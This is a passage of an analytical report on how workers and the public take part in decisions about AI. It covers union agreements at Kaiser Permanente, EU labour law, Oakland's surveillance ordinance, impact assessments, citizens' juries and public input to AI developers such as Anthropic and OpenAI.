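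In a flyer for members, UFCW Local 324 (2025), one of the unions, said Kaiser "must now notify unions" about new monitoring tools. It also said the unions had secured strong language on workers' ability to intervene in AI recommendations about patient care. Both claims have a basis in the text, but the flyer omits the references to local practice and to intervention "as appropriate". The phrase about intervention came out of an argument over who could override AI. Managers said licensed clinicians already had the legal authority to decide, while the unions wanted to protect the judgement of unlicensed staff too.

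An older agreement already protects workers from layoffs when Kaiser introduces new technology, and the researchers think this may explain why negotiators spent little time on job losses in the AI talks.

### After the agreement

During the broader contract talks, Alliance members went on strike for five days in October 2025, and one Alliance union held a much longer strike that ended in February 2026. Before that strike ended, Kaiser stopped national bargaining and moved the unresolved issues to local talks. On 16 April 2026, Holmes and Peasnall told Kaiser's staff that employees had ratified 52 local contracts (*Alliance union agreements ratified*, 2026). The contracts cover more than 61,000 people, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). Each contract has the AI agreement attached.

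The agreement gave the parties 120 days from ratification to set up the task force, a deadline that would have fallen in mid-August at the latest if they counted from Kaiser's announcement. By early December neither side appeared to have announced a meeting, although the task force could have met privately. In their July report, Kochan and colleagues described its launch as still to come. A September summary of that report, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*, says the task force "set enterprise-wide AI strategy", but the report describes only plans for it to oversee such work. So it is too early to call the agreement a success or a failure.

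Accounts from another group of Kaiser employees show why the monitoring terms matter. The California Nurses Association bargains separately for 25,000 nurses, including 1,000 in call centres. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses described how Kaiser monitors advice calls. They said that managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes with a patient, that Kaiser used software to predict whether they were being unproductive, and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse said she had cut short a conversation with a woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis, because she feared a reprimand.

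Kaiser denied using average call length to assess staff and said that people review the output of its tools. The nurses' accounts can't show how common these practices are. If the accounts are accurate, the nurses would have learned about the software from a notice like the one the Alliance negotiated, but the notice would not have limited how managers used the results. A German council could have refused to agree to the software until the employer accepted such limits. The Californian nurses have instead relied on pressure, including a one-day strike in March 2026. Vinasco (2026), in *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns*, reported plans for statewide pickets on 1 September.

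### Contracts with firmer limits

Other American unions have negotiated specific restrictions on AI. Hollywood's screenwriters won some of the best known after a long strike in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's contract with the studios, a company could not require a writer to use AI, and it had to tell a writer if any material it supplied came from AI. The company also could not count AI output as literary material, which protected writers' credits and pay.

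Under these terms, a writer could refuse to use a chatbot without understanding how it worked or proving that it did harm. But they did not give writers a say in which systems a studio bought or what it used them for elsewhere. Firm limits like these cover less than Kaiser's promise of involvement but are easier to enforce.

Journalists at the American news organisation Politico have tested such limits in arbitration. Their contract required 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect their work, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two AI products, one of which published live summaries of political events. Readers had already seen the summaries, so the ruling could not prevent the launch. Still, the union could take its complaint to someone outside the company with the power to rule on it, an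 option Kaiser's task force does not have.

Some agreements begin with a trial. Kochan and colleagues describe one between the state of Pennsylvania and the Service Employees International Union, which provides for a pilot of AI in state employees' work, followed by an evaluation. They consider this agreement the closest to Kaiser's approach. They acknowledge that the Kaiser agreement focuses less on protective limits, perhaps because local contracts cover those. A union could seek both firm rules on discipline and monitoring and a joint body to discuss which problems are worth solving with AI.

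### European duties

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies whether or not a country has strong works councils. It classes certain uses in employment as high-risk, such as screening job candidates and evaluating performance. Before an employer uses a high-risk system at work, Article 26(7) requires it to inform the affected workers and their representatives. Covington points out that this duty does not cover systems outside the high-risk category.

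The duty requires only notice, and its starting date has been in question. The Act adopted in 2024 set it at 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for employment systems. German councils' rights under the Works Constitution Act already apply, whichever date holds. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU might therefore break the law by using software that rates empathy, like the software Kaiser's nurses described.

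People who find work through apps often have no works council and may never meet their colleagues. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor the workers or make decisions about them, and to consult the representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's fees if they are proportionate.

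The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of these systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives, and to have a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive gives platform workers notice, consultation and expert help, but not the power to block a system, which German works councils have.

Similar protections may eventually reach other workers. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting unions and employers about a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. It planned to propose a law by the end of 2026, but workers would gain no new rights until the European Parliament and national governments had adopted it.

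### Whether representation slows adoption

Among lawyers who advise employers, Markgraf writes that co-decision rights "frequently" thwart IT projects, and Luther complains that some councils obstruct projects simply to exercise their rights. At Kaiser, managers stressed speed more often than any other interest, and some warned that delays could harm patients. These worries are reasonable, because Section 87 is broad enough to cover harmless software, and a hospital might lose months arguing over a tool that would help doctors find tumours.

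But leaving workers out can also cause delays. Union representatives at Kaiser said that the organisation had bought or introduced some tools before workers could comment, and that this had slowed the tools' effective use. Even the CHRO Association, whose members negotiate for employers, recommends involving works councils early. It says councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows.

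Works councils have not stopped German companies from adopting AI. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's surveys, the share of companies using at least one AI application in regular operation rose from 50 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2025, though the 2025 sample included many companies that had not taken part the year before. Every company surveyed had a council, so these figures cannot show whether adoption would have been faster without one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project studying German works councils, describes the effect of workers' influence on AI adoption as largely unstudied.

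Some delay is worth accepting when a system can lead to people losing their jobs. For other systems, agreements can limit the delay. The insurer and its council might agree on four weeks to review ordinary software and longer for anything that scores individuals, and choose an outside expert in advance so they don't have to argue about one each time.

### Workers and patients without a seat

TechEquity (2025) calls unions the most effective institutions for giving American workers influence over technology, but notes that only a minority of workers belong to one. Employers without unions could copy Kaiser's teams and task force, but Kochan and colleagues doubt whether managers would take input seriously from workers who had no collective power. German works councils do represent non-union staff, but only at workplaces where employees have elected one.

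Even at Kaiser, the Alliance represents only about a quarter of the workforce. The negotiators did not decide how to involve the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, a separate group whose members will use many of the same systems.

Kaiser's 12.9 million members, the people it insures and treats, had no seat in the talks either, so they could not correct the negotiators' guesses about patients, though these may have been good. The negotiators often discussed how they thought patients would feel, such as confused or afraid of losing human contact. Some mentioned that Black communities had historical reasons to distrust how institutions handle their data.

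Workers and patients often want the same thing. A nurse who objects to a 15-minute limit on calls is also defending the patient. But suppose software could review recorded calls for missed signs of a heart attack. Patients might want it to check every call, while nurses might fear punishment for each mistake it found. A union could agree to the reviews on condition that managers never use them for discipline. Nurses and patients could still disagree about whether Kaiser should tell patients about every mistake, so patients would need their own representatives.

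## Public boards, hearings and impact assessments

Like Kaiser's patients, people affected by a public body's AI systems rarely take part in negotiations over them. But they may be able to speak at a hearing, join a board that reviews purchases, or comment on a written assessment of a system's possible effects. How much this helps depends on when officials ask them and what officials must do with the answers. Oakland, California, involves a citizen commission before the city looks for a vendor. Detroit's council heard from residents three years after the police had signed a contract for facial recognition. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consulted mainly professionals about a tool that scores families.

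### Oakland's surveillance ordinance

Oakland's law grew out of a dispute over the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance hub that the city planned with its port. According to CityLab (2019), emails revealed that the center's real purpose was to spy on protesters, and the city scaled the project back. A temporary committee wrote privacy rules for the center and suggested that the city needed something more permanent. Around the start of 2016, the council created the Privacy Advisory Commission. A City of Oakland report had proposed that the mayor appoint nine members, at least six of them residents, with the council's approval.

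The council adopted a surveillance ordinance in 2018 and amended it in January 2021. It covers devices and software that gather or analyse information about identifiable people, including licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and programs that monitor social media. As with German works councils' rights over monitoring devices, nobody has to prove that a product contains AI. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out these steps:

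| Step | What city staff must do | What the commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the commission's chair before seeking money or asking vendors for proposals | Support the idea, object, suggest changes or take no action |
| Impact report | Describe the technology's purpose, cost, effects, alternatives and record elsewhere, and draft a policy for its use | Review both documents at a public meeting |
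| Recommendation | Pass the commission's proposed changes to the council | Advise the council to adopt, modify or reject the policy |
| Council vote | Bring the proposal to a public meeting | Nothing further |
| Annual report | Account for use, data sharing, complaints, breaches, costs and results | Advise the council to continue, change or end the use |

The notice rule sets a clear starting point, which the Kaiser agreement lacks. At that stage, a resident can still argue for better street lighting instead of cameras.

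In the impact report, staff must list every alternative they considered, with or without new technology, and explain why each is inadequate. They must also report known failures in other cities. But the staff who want the technology write the report, and they draw partly on the manufacturer's product descriptions.

The council can approve a technology only after considering the commission's advice. It must also find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. After each annual report, the council reconsiders whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If it decides they no longer do, the city must stop using the technology.

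The commission cannot stop a purchase. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go to the council without one. When the ordinance passed, the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* described it as requiring "review and approval" by both the commission and the council, which overstates the commission's power. The commission's binding powers concern procedure. It ranked the technologies the city already owned by their potential effect on civil liberties, and staff had to bring them for review in that order. It can also decide whether staff may omit the race of the people surveilled from an annual report. The commission's role is consultative, although it has far better information and is involved earlier than most people who are consulted.

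Police can skip this process in "exigent circumstances", when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury, or that someone is about to destroy evidence of a death or serious injury. A similar exception covers events that attract at least 10,000 people. Staff must stop using the technology when the emergency or event ends, then report to the commission at its next meeting. They have seven days to return any technology they acquired, unless the council approves it or grants an extension.

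Anyone can sue to make the city comply with these rules, and a person whom the city has surveilled unlawfully can recover at least $1,000. The city pays the legal costs of people who win.

### What the commission has won and lost

The commission's members have helped to keep some systems out of Oakland. A proposal to ban facial recognition appears under the names Hofer and Patterson in a May agenda from Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission (2019). In September 2020, the commission considered extending the ban to predictive policing and remote biometric surveillance, which identifies people by features such as their gait. The January 2021 ordinance prohibits all three. Its definition of predictive policing includes software that forecasts where or when crime is likely, so Oakland's police could not lawfully use a system like the Dutch Crime Anticipation System. The ban on facial recognition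 was probably easier to win because no city department had proposed buying the technology.

The commission had less success against a technology that the police were already using. In 2025 the police sought a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety for 290 plate readers, 40 cameras that can pan and zoom, and software to bring in footage from privately owned cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October, and a council committee split 2–2 in November. Another committee nevertheless sent it to the full council. On 16 December, after hearing from 145 members of the public, the council approved the plan 7–1, as Local News Matters reported.

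The opposition did affect the terms. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants or people seeking reproductive or gender-affirming care. Two councillors added safeguards against sharing data with agencies outside California and a requirement for five independent audits over the life of the contract. In a presentation, the City of Berkeley (2026) said its proposed penalties for data breaches mirrored those Oakland's council had approved.

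Eight months after the vote, the city still had not signed the contract, according to a local reporter interviewed in the Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). He had confirmed this with the police but could only guess at the reason. The police appeared to be using the existing plate readers under an older agreement with the state highway patrol. The new cameras were on hold, and presumably so were the audits. He also said the police's annual report showed more than half a billion plate readings in 2025. The public might never have seen that figure without the ordinance.

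San Diego has a similar system, under a city ordinance that provides for a Privacy Advisory Board and annual reports. Its council voted 7–0 to end its relationship with Flock on 16 November 2026, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper story republished by an advocacy group. Two cities with similar procedures therefore reached opposite decisions within a year. These procedures can force officials to explain themselves in public, but the decision still depends on the council majority.

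Oakland's commission also struggles to do its work. City staff expected its workload to fall once it had reviewed the city's existing equipment (City of Oakland, 2017). But commissioners are volunteers with no full-time staff to gather information from departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. In November 2025, the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city over the police department's compliance, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June lists five commissioners, the minimum for a quorum, so a single absence would have prevented the commission from doing business.

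### Meetings in Allegheny County and hearings in Detroit

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compares Oakland with two places where participation had weaker legal backing. Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected maltreatment to the child welfare hotline, the tool scores the risk to the child using data the county already holds about the family. The county had sought competitive bids for the tool and commissioned an outside ethical review, and it later published evaluations.

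The county also held six meetings about the project, including three early ones for "key external stakeholders". According to an evaluation, the county consulted caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Parents whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents that Pandey and Saxena examined. Some may have attended without being recorded, but nothing in the county's account indicates that it sought them out.

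The documents also contain little about what people asked for. When asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, presenters answered that it would use only data the county already had. In separate research published in 2019, affected families objected to the treatment of poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that considered this objection. The ethical reviewers wrote that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument available, but they were addressing accuracy rather than the families' concern about what the county should count as risk.

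Pandey and Saxena identify no change to the tool that resulted from the meetings. According to research they cite, the score alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports selected for investigation, but workers who could depart from the score reduced the disparity to 9 per cent.

In Detroit, residents were much more visible, but the council heard them late. The police signed a facial recognition contract with DataWorks Plus in 2017 and used the technology with Project Green Light, a network of surveillance cameras. According to Pandey and Saxena, neither the public nor the council had a say. By September 2020, when the council voted on extending the contract, a coalition of civil rights groups had been campaigning against the technology for years.

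Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that Detroit was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. She objected to any use of the system, even a more accurate version. The council extended the contract, and Councillor James Tate explained his vote by saying that people wanted every available tool to secure justice.

The campaign did lead to a law that, since 2021, has required a public hearing and a council vote before Detroit deploys new surveillance technology. Like Oakland's ordinance, it has an exception for exigent circumstances. Petty objected that the police would define those circumstances and that the council could approve extensions in closed session. Oakland's police also decide first whether circumstances are exigent, but the ordinance there defines the term and sets a seven-day limit on keeping equipment.

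### What official records leave out

Pandey and Saxena argue that Detroit and Allegheny County share a problem that better meetings would not fix, which they call the "legibility trap". Agencies account for participation by recording it in categories they choose before anyone speaks. A form might have space for the number of meetings, the topics raised and the changes requested. Someone who says "do not use this system" has requested no change to it, so the agency either leaves the objection out or records it as one preference among many.

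The study draws on 22 documents from the three places, including contracts, policies, evaluations and ordinances. For each document, the researchers noted whose voice appears, what words describe people's contributions, how officials justify decisions, where the public's views appear, and what is missing. For example, the county's statement about its six meetings presents the county as active and reports how many meetings took place, but includes nothing that anyone said at them.

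The method has trouble supporting the broader claim. To show that an official record left out an objection, a researcher needs both the record and independent evidence that someone raised the objection. For Detroit's 2020 hearing, Pandey and Saxena relied on quotations in a report by the radio station WDET rather than the council's minutes. A journalist chose those quotations, so they can't show what the minutes left out or whether another councillor answered Petty. For Allegheny County, the list of documents includes none produced by the community. The families' objection comes from research published three years after the tool's launch, which can't show that anyone raised it at the meetings.

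One of the study's main comparisons is also uneven. Pandey and Saxena compare the county's description of community engagement, taken from a page of frequently asked questions, with Oakland's ordinance, which requires the council to consider the commission's advice. The legal difference between the two places is real, but the wording of these documents exaggerates it because a page written for the public naturally describes what an agency has done rather than imposing duties as a law does.

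Oakland's bans are harder to reconcile with the claim that official records filter out demands not to deploy. Commissioners put such demands on a public agenda, and the council made them law. Pandey and Saxena do not discuss the bans, although their documents include the amended ordinance. They say Oakland partly escaped the trap for four reasons: the power to refuse was in the law before any consultation began, the reviewing body was outside the police, the city had to justify the technology, and it had to do so again every year. These conditions are sensible, but the power to refuse belongs to the council rather than the commission, as the Flock vote showed.

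Reading documents also does not measure what happened to people. The study lists both a July 2019 draft of the Detroit police's facial recognition policy and a 2019 policy, but its findings do not compare them. In September 2019, the city's civilian police board adopted rules that excluded live video and limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. Campaigners did not get the end to the technology that they wanted, but a resident accused of shoplifting would have been better off under the new rules. A study of how officials describe participation can miss that benefit.

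Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that their method depends on judgement and needs clearer rules, more coders and more documents. They chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the problem, so the study can't show how common it is. Its firmest finding is that Allegheny County could describe community engagement as a priority without reporting what the community had said. Residents elsewhere can easily look for the same gap by checking whether an agency's record has a place for the objection "do not buy this", and whether a named official had to reply.

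### A ledger of contributions

Another response to vanishing input is to track it. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "participation ledger", a structured record that links what people contributed to what developers changed. Suppose residents try out an AI tool that generates pictures of future streets, and notice that it leaves out continuous paths for wheelchair users. The ledger would work as follows:

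1. The project records the complaint, who made it and in what role, and the terms of consent and pay.
2. When developers change the system in response, they link the change to the complaint.
3. They add a test, such as a set of prompts and a guide for scoring the pictures, and run it again on every new version.
4. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "voucher" asking the organisation to pause that function until it works.

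People can also earn credits when a test they contributed catches a fault, and an organisation could convert those credits into pay. The tests may be the most useful part, because they would show if an update had undone an improvement that residents had secured.

Mushkani based the ledger's design on public documents from four urban AI projects. None fully specified which contributions had led to which changes, and only one gave clear terms for paying participants. Mushkani also checked that sample entries fitted the proposed format. But no public body has yet used the ledger with a working system, so its effects are unknown.

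The ledger would make it harder for an agency to cite six meetings as evidence of influence, because an auditor could see if no change followed from them. But the ledger is designed to record improvements to a system. The wheelchair complaint leads to a change and a test, but Petty's demand would lead to neither, because a city that had never deployed facial recognition would have no new version to test. Pandey and Saxena expect better records in general to have this effect, filtering "the same way, at a higher resolution".

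Vouchers come closer to meeting the criticism because they can pause part of a system. But they only work if the organisation that adopts the ledger builds the pause into its own controls or its contract with the vendor. A city that disliked the idea could keep the records and leave out the vouchers. Mushkani accepts that the ledger could encourage "performative compliance", in which organisations fill in fields instead of sharing power. It could also expose people who dissent, because it links them to what they said.

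Pandey and Saxena accept record-keeping, but they want agencies to publish demands not to deploy a system and to treat a failure to answer them as a fault requiring correction. A ledger could include such demands if it had an entry for refusals, with a deadline for a written answer before the contract is signed. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), makes related proposals for logs of disagreement and outright prohibitions. In one workshop for the thesis, residents compared pictures from two AI models. Of their 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the model trained on local preferences, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 favoured neither. A record of only which model won would have left out this last group, more than half of the total.

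Even with a complete record of refusals, the agency would still make the decision. The record would help residents most where a law like Oakland's requires elected officials to respond, or lets residents sue when officials don't.

### Impact assessments in Canada and the European Union

An impact assessment, such as Oakland's impact report, is a written study of how a system may affect people. Canada and the European Union also require assessments, and the questions in them affect which objections officials have to consider.

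Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support decisions about people, and to publish the results. In this online questionnaire, answers about risk produce an impact score, which places the system on one of four levels, and answers about safeguards produce a mitigation score. The department must also state whether it considered a process without automation and what would happen if it did not deploy the system, so readers can see how it justified using a system at all.

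In the questionnaire, the department also reports whom it has consulted inside and outside government. Consultation earns points towards the mitigation score, even if everyone consulted opposed the system. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points has its impact score cut by 15 per cent. A system that scored 58 per cent of the maximum for impact would fall to about 49 per cent, and so from the third level, where a human must make the final decision, to the second, where the system can decide alone. Consultation supplies only some of the mitigation points, but it could help a department qualify for these lighter safeguards.

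The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Like the duty to notify workers, it starts when the Act's high-risk rules take effect. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation then reports the results to a national regulator.

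Article 27 does not require the organisation to consult the people affected. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says only that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The European Parliament wanted a firmer duty in 2023, but the final law left it out. EU data protection law goes slightly further. An organisation that has to assess the risks of processing personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", which leaves it considerable room to decide against consulting them.

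Suppose tenants thought their housing office should hire more plumbers instead of buying software to rank repairs. Oakland's impact report and Canada's questionnaire would both require officials to address alternatives to the software. The list in Article 27 starts from how the organisation intends to use the software, so officials could complete the assessment without mentioning the option of hiring more plumbers.

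## Citizens' juries and public input to AI developers

Officials who write an impact assessment can choose whom to consult, and public hearings tend to attract people who already hold strong views. To try to avoid both problems, the organisers of a citizens' jury choose a small group that resembles the population, pay its members to hear evidence and discuss it for several days, and ask them for recommendations. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s, and researchers have since used it for health questions such as genetic testing and screening. More recently, AI companies have tried related methods to find out how the public wants their models to behave.

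### How a jury works

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 jurors, who met for five days to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

Some organisers draw names by lottery, but the British organisers advertised, mainly on a job website. From 451 applicants, they chose 36 whose age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment roughly matched the census. They also balanced opinions, so that 64 per cent of the jurors were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions, the same share as in a national survey. People who answer an advert for a week of discussion may still be unusual in ways the organisers didn't measure. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses, which makes it easier for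 people who couldn't afford a week without pay to take part.

The social enterprise Citizens' Juries c.i.c. decided what the jurors needed to know, wrote a brief for expert witnesses and recruited them. Some witnesses argued for a position, and others gave a neutral account. Three people with no stake in the result checked the slides, scenarios and questionnaires for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

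The jurors questioned the witnesses, then listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option in small groups. They voted anonymously, so nobody had to defend a vote to a more confident juror.

Each jury also wrote a report in its own words. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had helped to fund the juries, and it drew on their findings in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Under the guidance, organisations should consider the context and the effect on individuals when they explain AI decisions. The jurors could only advise, but they reported to a regulator that was about to write guidance on the subject.

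### Accuracy and explanations in four settings

The jurors considered four uses of AI and chose among three imaginary systems for each. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert. C was more accurate than the expert but explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
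| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Judging whether an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors' views on explanations depended largely on what a person could do with one. In the kidney case, jurors in Coventry compared a match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also expected more bias in the data behind hiring and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge it. Some argued instead that an AI system could correct the biases of human decision-makers.

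These preferences are more specific than the general preference for accuracy that Nussberger and colleagues found in survey experiments. Because of them, the researchers who studied the juries argued against applying one legal rule on explanations to every field.

The juries were too small to measure public opinion, however. On hiring, the Manchester jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. A regulator with only one jury would have found either a clear preference or none, depending on the city.

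### How organisers steer the result

All three options on the ballot were automated systems, so jurors could not vote for a person to make the decision. The researchers also based the question on the assumption that explanations reduce accuracy, although they acknowledge that simple models are sometimes just as accurate. They set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real products. The 33 jurors who chose the opaque kidney system could therefore take it as given that it outperformed human experts. A hospital would first have to establish that about a real product, and jurors might choose differently if the advantage were small or the evidence weak.

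The researchers accept that the choice of witnesses may also have affected the comparison. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. For hiring and criminal justice, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would be using the systems. A rejected applicant or a former defendant might have made the jurors even keener on explanations.

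Checking materials for balance doesn't fix a badly chosen question. Suppose the housing office asked a jury which of two products ranks repairs more fairly. It could give both vendors equal time and never mention the shortage of plumbers. It would learn more by asking how to get urgent repairs done sooner, letting jurors call their own witness, and putting "neither product" on the ballot.

### A 2025 panel on AI agents

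A deliberative poll is similar to a citizens' jury but has more participants. They answer a survey, receive balanced information, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The organisers learn how opinions have changed but do not get a joint recommendation.

In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a public deliberation with 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, the companies Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

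Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks, but more open to them if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing from their location or language.

A product designer can use such answers. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question is about whether a company should hold an agent back until it is safer. Stanford has planned a second forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope.

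*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had held a month earlier with a different panel, made up of 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. They discussed what governments should require of companies, using proposals in a Colorado law that regulates predictive algorithms used in decisions. The lab also surveyed control groups, which help to separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

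### The public constitution of 2023

Developers can also use public input to train a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. Anthropic was already training its models on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project said in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that training on a constitution offered a direct way to steer a model, so the public could write the principles instead.

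In the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

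Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and some that the training method could not implement, such as one saying that AI should report illegal activity. A participant's clear demand could therefore be removed because it did not fit the training method, before most other participants could vote on it.

Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and scored each statement:

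score = probability that a member of A agrees × probability that a member of B agrees

If 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it scored only 0.475, however large the first group was. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was therefore 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would have just missed it.

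*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees promise in the method but notes that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits this, because neither group can get a statement approved alone. But it protects only the two groups the software finds. If disabled people were spread across both groups, they would have no separate say over a principle that mattered mainly to them.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model used these instructions to choose the better answer in each pair, and those choices shaped how it learned to respond.

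To test the effect of public input, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written with the public and one standard. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution emphasized objectivity and access for disabled people more, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model produced an explanation of why scientists consider the landing real, while the standard model produced a refusal.

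Nobody measured directly whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely models trained this way follow a particular principle was still an open question. Participants also did not decide what should happen when two principles conflict, so that was left to the model.

In March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company chose which of the public's principles to adopt.

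### Consultations at OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave grants to outside teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It then formed a Collective Alignment team to build on their work, as it explained on its online forum.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts chosen by the company, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this figure depends on how the AI model interprets the document and that the company's choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

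Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided what to do with them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had also supported two changes that OpenAI did not adopt. It rejected allowing more tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting, and it deferred a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

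The refusal on political content is defensible. Participants judged single answers, so they learned little about what might happen if campaigns used the tool on millions of voters. A jury with several days and expert witnesses could have considered that risk. But OpenAI didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, and it listed concerns about legitimacy among the limitations.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published criteria for good AI answers that study participants had written or rated. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The main criteria for that answer included warning about legal penalties and challenging the manager's stereotype. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that better met the crowd's criteria in slightly more than 60 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per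 cent by chance.

Written criteria are easier to dispute than a bare ranking. But participants could not see the criteria others had added, so they could not persuade each other. A shorter version of the dataset keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and often reflects participants' dominant views.

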